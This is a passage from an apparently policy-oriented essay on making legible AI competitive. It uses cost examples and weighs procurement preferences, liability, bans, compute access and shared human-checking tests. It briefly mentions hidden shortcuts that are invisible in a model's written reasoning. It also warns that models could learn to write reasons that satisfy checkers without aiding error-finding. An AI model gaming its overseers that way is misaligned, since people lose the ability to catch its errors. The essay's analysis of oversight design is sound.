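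Most of the $410 billion went to data centers and the equipment in them rather than research, and some of that capacity serves customers who have nothing to do with AI. For research on legibility, $100 million is a lot. At $1 million per researcher a year, including computing, it would pay for 100 people for a year, five times as many as wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. But it could not pay for a legible competitor to the leading models, so a funder who wants people to use legible AI has to influence what others buy and build.

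### One buyer's choice

Imagine a company choosing between two AI systems for 1,000 tasks. Each success earns $1, and each error that nobody catches costs $20. The opaque system makes 50 errors, and nobody catches any of them. The legible system makes 80, but people can read its reasons and catch some of its errors in time:

```
opaque system:  950 × $1 − 50 × $20 = −$50
legible system: 920 × $1 − (80 − errors caught) × $20
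```

The legible system does better than the other system only if people catch more than about 39% of its errors. If they catch 32 of the 80 errors, it loses $40, while the other system loses $50. The company could also use neither system and lose nothing, and the legible system does better than that only if people catch more than 34 errors, or about 43%.

This example favors the legible system because it treats checking as free. If checking costs 10 cents a task, people have to catch about 46% of the legible system's errors for it to beat the opaque one. The example also leaves out monitoring of the opaque system's written reasoning, which might catch some of its errors. If a monitor caught 10 of the 50, the opaque system would earn $150, and people would have to catch about 52% of the legible system's errors. Keeping deep learning readable therefore makes a replacement harder to sell.

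Nobody knows what share of errors people would catch in most real jobs. It probably depends as much on the people and the time they have as on the system.

### Levers other than grants

A government can change the buyer's choice without funding any research. Each row below changes one thing about the original example:

| Change | Result of the best alternative | Errors people must catch in the legible system |
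|---|---|---|
| None | −$50 | 39% |
| Government pays 10 cents more per task for legible AI | −$50 | 33% |
| Buyer bears only $1 of the cost of each error | $900 | 75% |
| Law forbids the opaque system | $0, from using no AI | 43% |
| Legible system makes 60 errors instead of 80 | −$50 | 18% |
| Both systems make 20 fewer errors | $370 | 53% |

**Procurement rules** that favor legible systems, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed, work like the subsidy in the second row. ARIA offers its teams support toward real-world adoption, which is weaker than a promise to buy. A purchasing preference could have lasting effects through lock-in if legible systems are already close to competitive. If they are far behind, the government will mostly get worse software for its own offices. Suppliers may also just label their existing products as legible.

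Regulation can make the buyer pay for harm to other people. Suppose a lender uses AI to assess loans, and each error costs the lender $1 and the applicant $19. If people catch half of the legible system's errors, that system produces a total benefit of $120 for the lender and applicants combined, while the opaque system produces a loss of $50. But the lender earns $880 with the legible system and $900 with the opaque one, so it chooses the opaque one. A law that made the lender bear more than $3 per error would reverse that choice.

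Raising the penalty further has limits. However large the penalty, people have to catch at least 30 of the legible system's 80 errors, or 37.5%, to bring the uncaught ones down to the opaque system's 50. Banning the opaque system is more drastic, and the lender may respond by using no AI. That may be acceptable for loans, but it would be a serious loss in medicine if the opaque system was saving lives.

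A law can also require companies to explain their systems' decisions, but companies could comply with explanations that sound good but don't help anyone catch errors. Winter and O'Keefe argue that advances in AI's abilities must not reduce scrutiny. To enforce that, a regulator would have to know how developers trained their models as well as what the models write, since Google's hidden shortcuts would have been easy to miss for anyone who read only the model's reasoning.

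**Access to computing power** could lower the share of errors that people must catch more than any other change in the table, provided it makes the legible system more accurate. Cutting that system's errors from 80 to 60 lowers the share from 39% to 18%. Watney argued that efforts to involve academics in shaping AI would have limited effect until academics had this kind of access. But if the opaque system also makes 20 fewer errors, the share rises to 53%, because uncaught errors are then less of a problem for its users. Public computing power would therefore have to improve legible systems faster than companies improve opaque ones, which is difficult when the companies have so much more computing power.

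Shared tests could give buyers and regulators a measure they lack of how much a system's reasons help people catch its errors. A tester could plant errors in a system's work, give the work to two groups of people who do that job, and show the system's reasons to only one group. The tester would then count the errors each group catches. If people catch 45% with the reasons and 40% without them, most of the benefit comes from careful checking, and an opaque system might get that benefit too.

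Companies are unlikely to organize such a test themselves. Watney complained that they choose or create tests that make their own models look good, and proposed public rankings like those the US standards agency runs for face recognition. The test would cost much less than developing a new kind of AI, though using human checkers would make it slower and more expensive than counting wrong words in a transcript. The organizers would have to change the planted errors regularly and keep developers from training on the scores. Otherwise, models could learn to write reasons that satisfy the checkers without helping them find mistakes.
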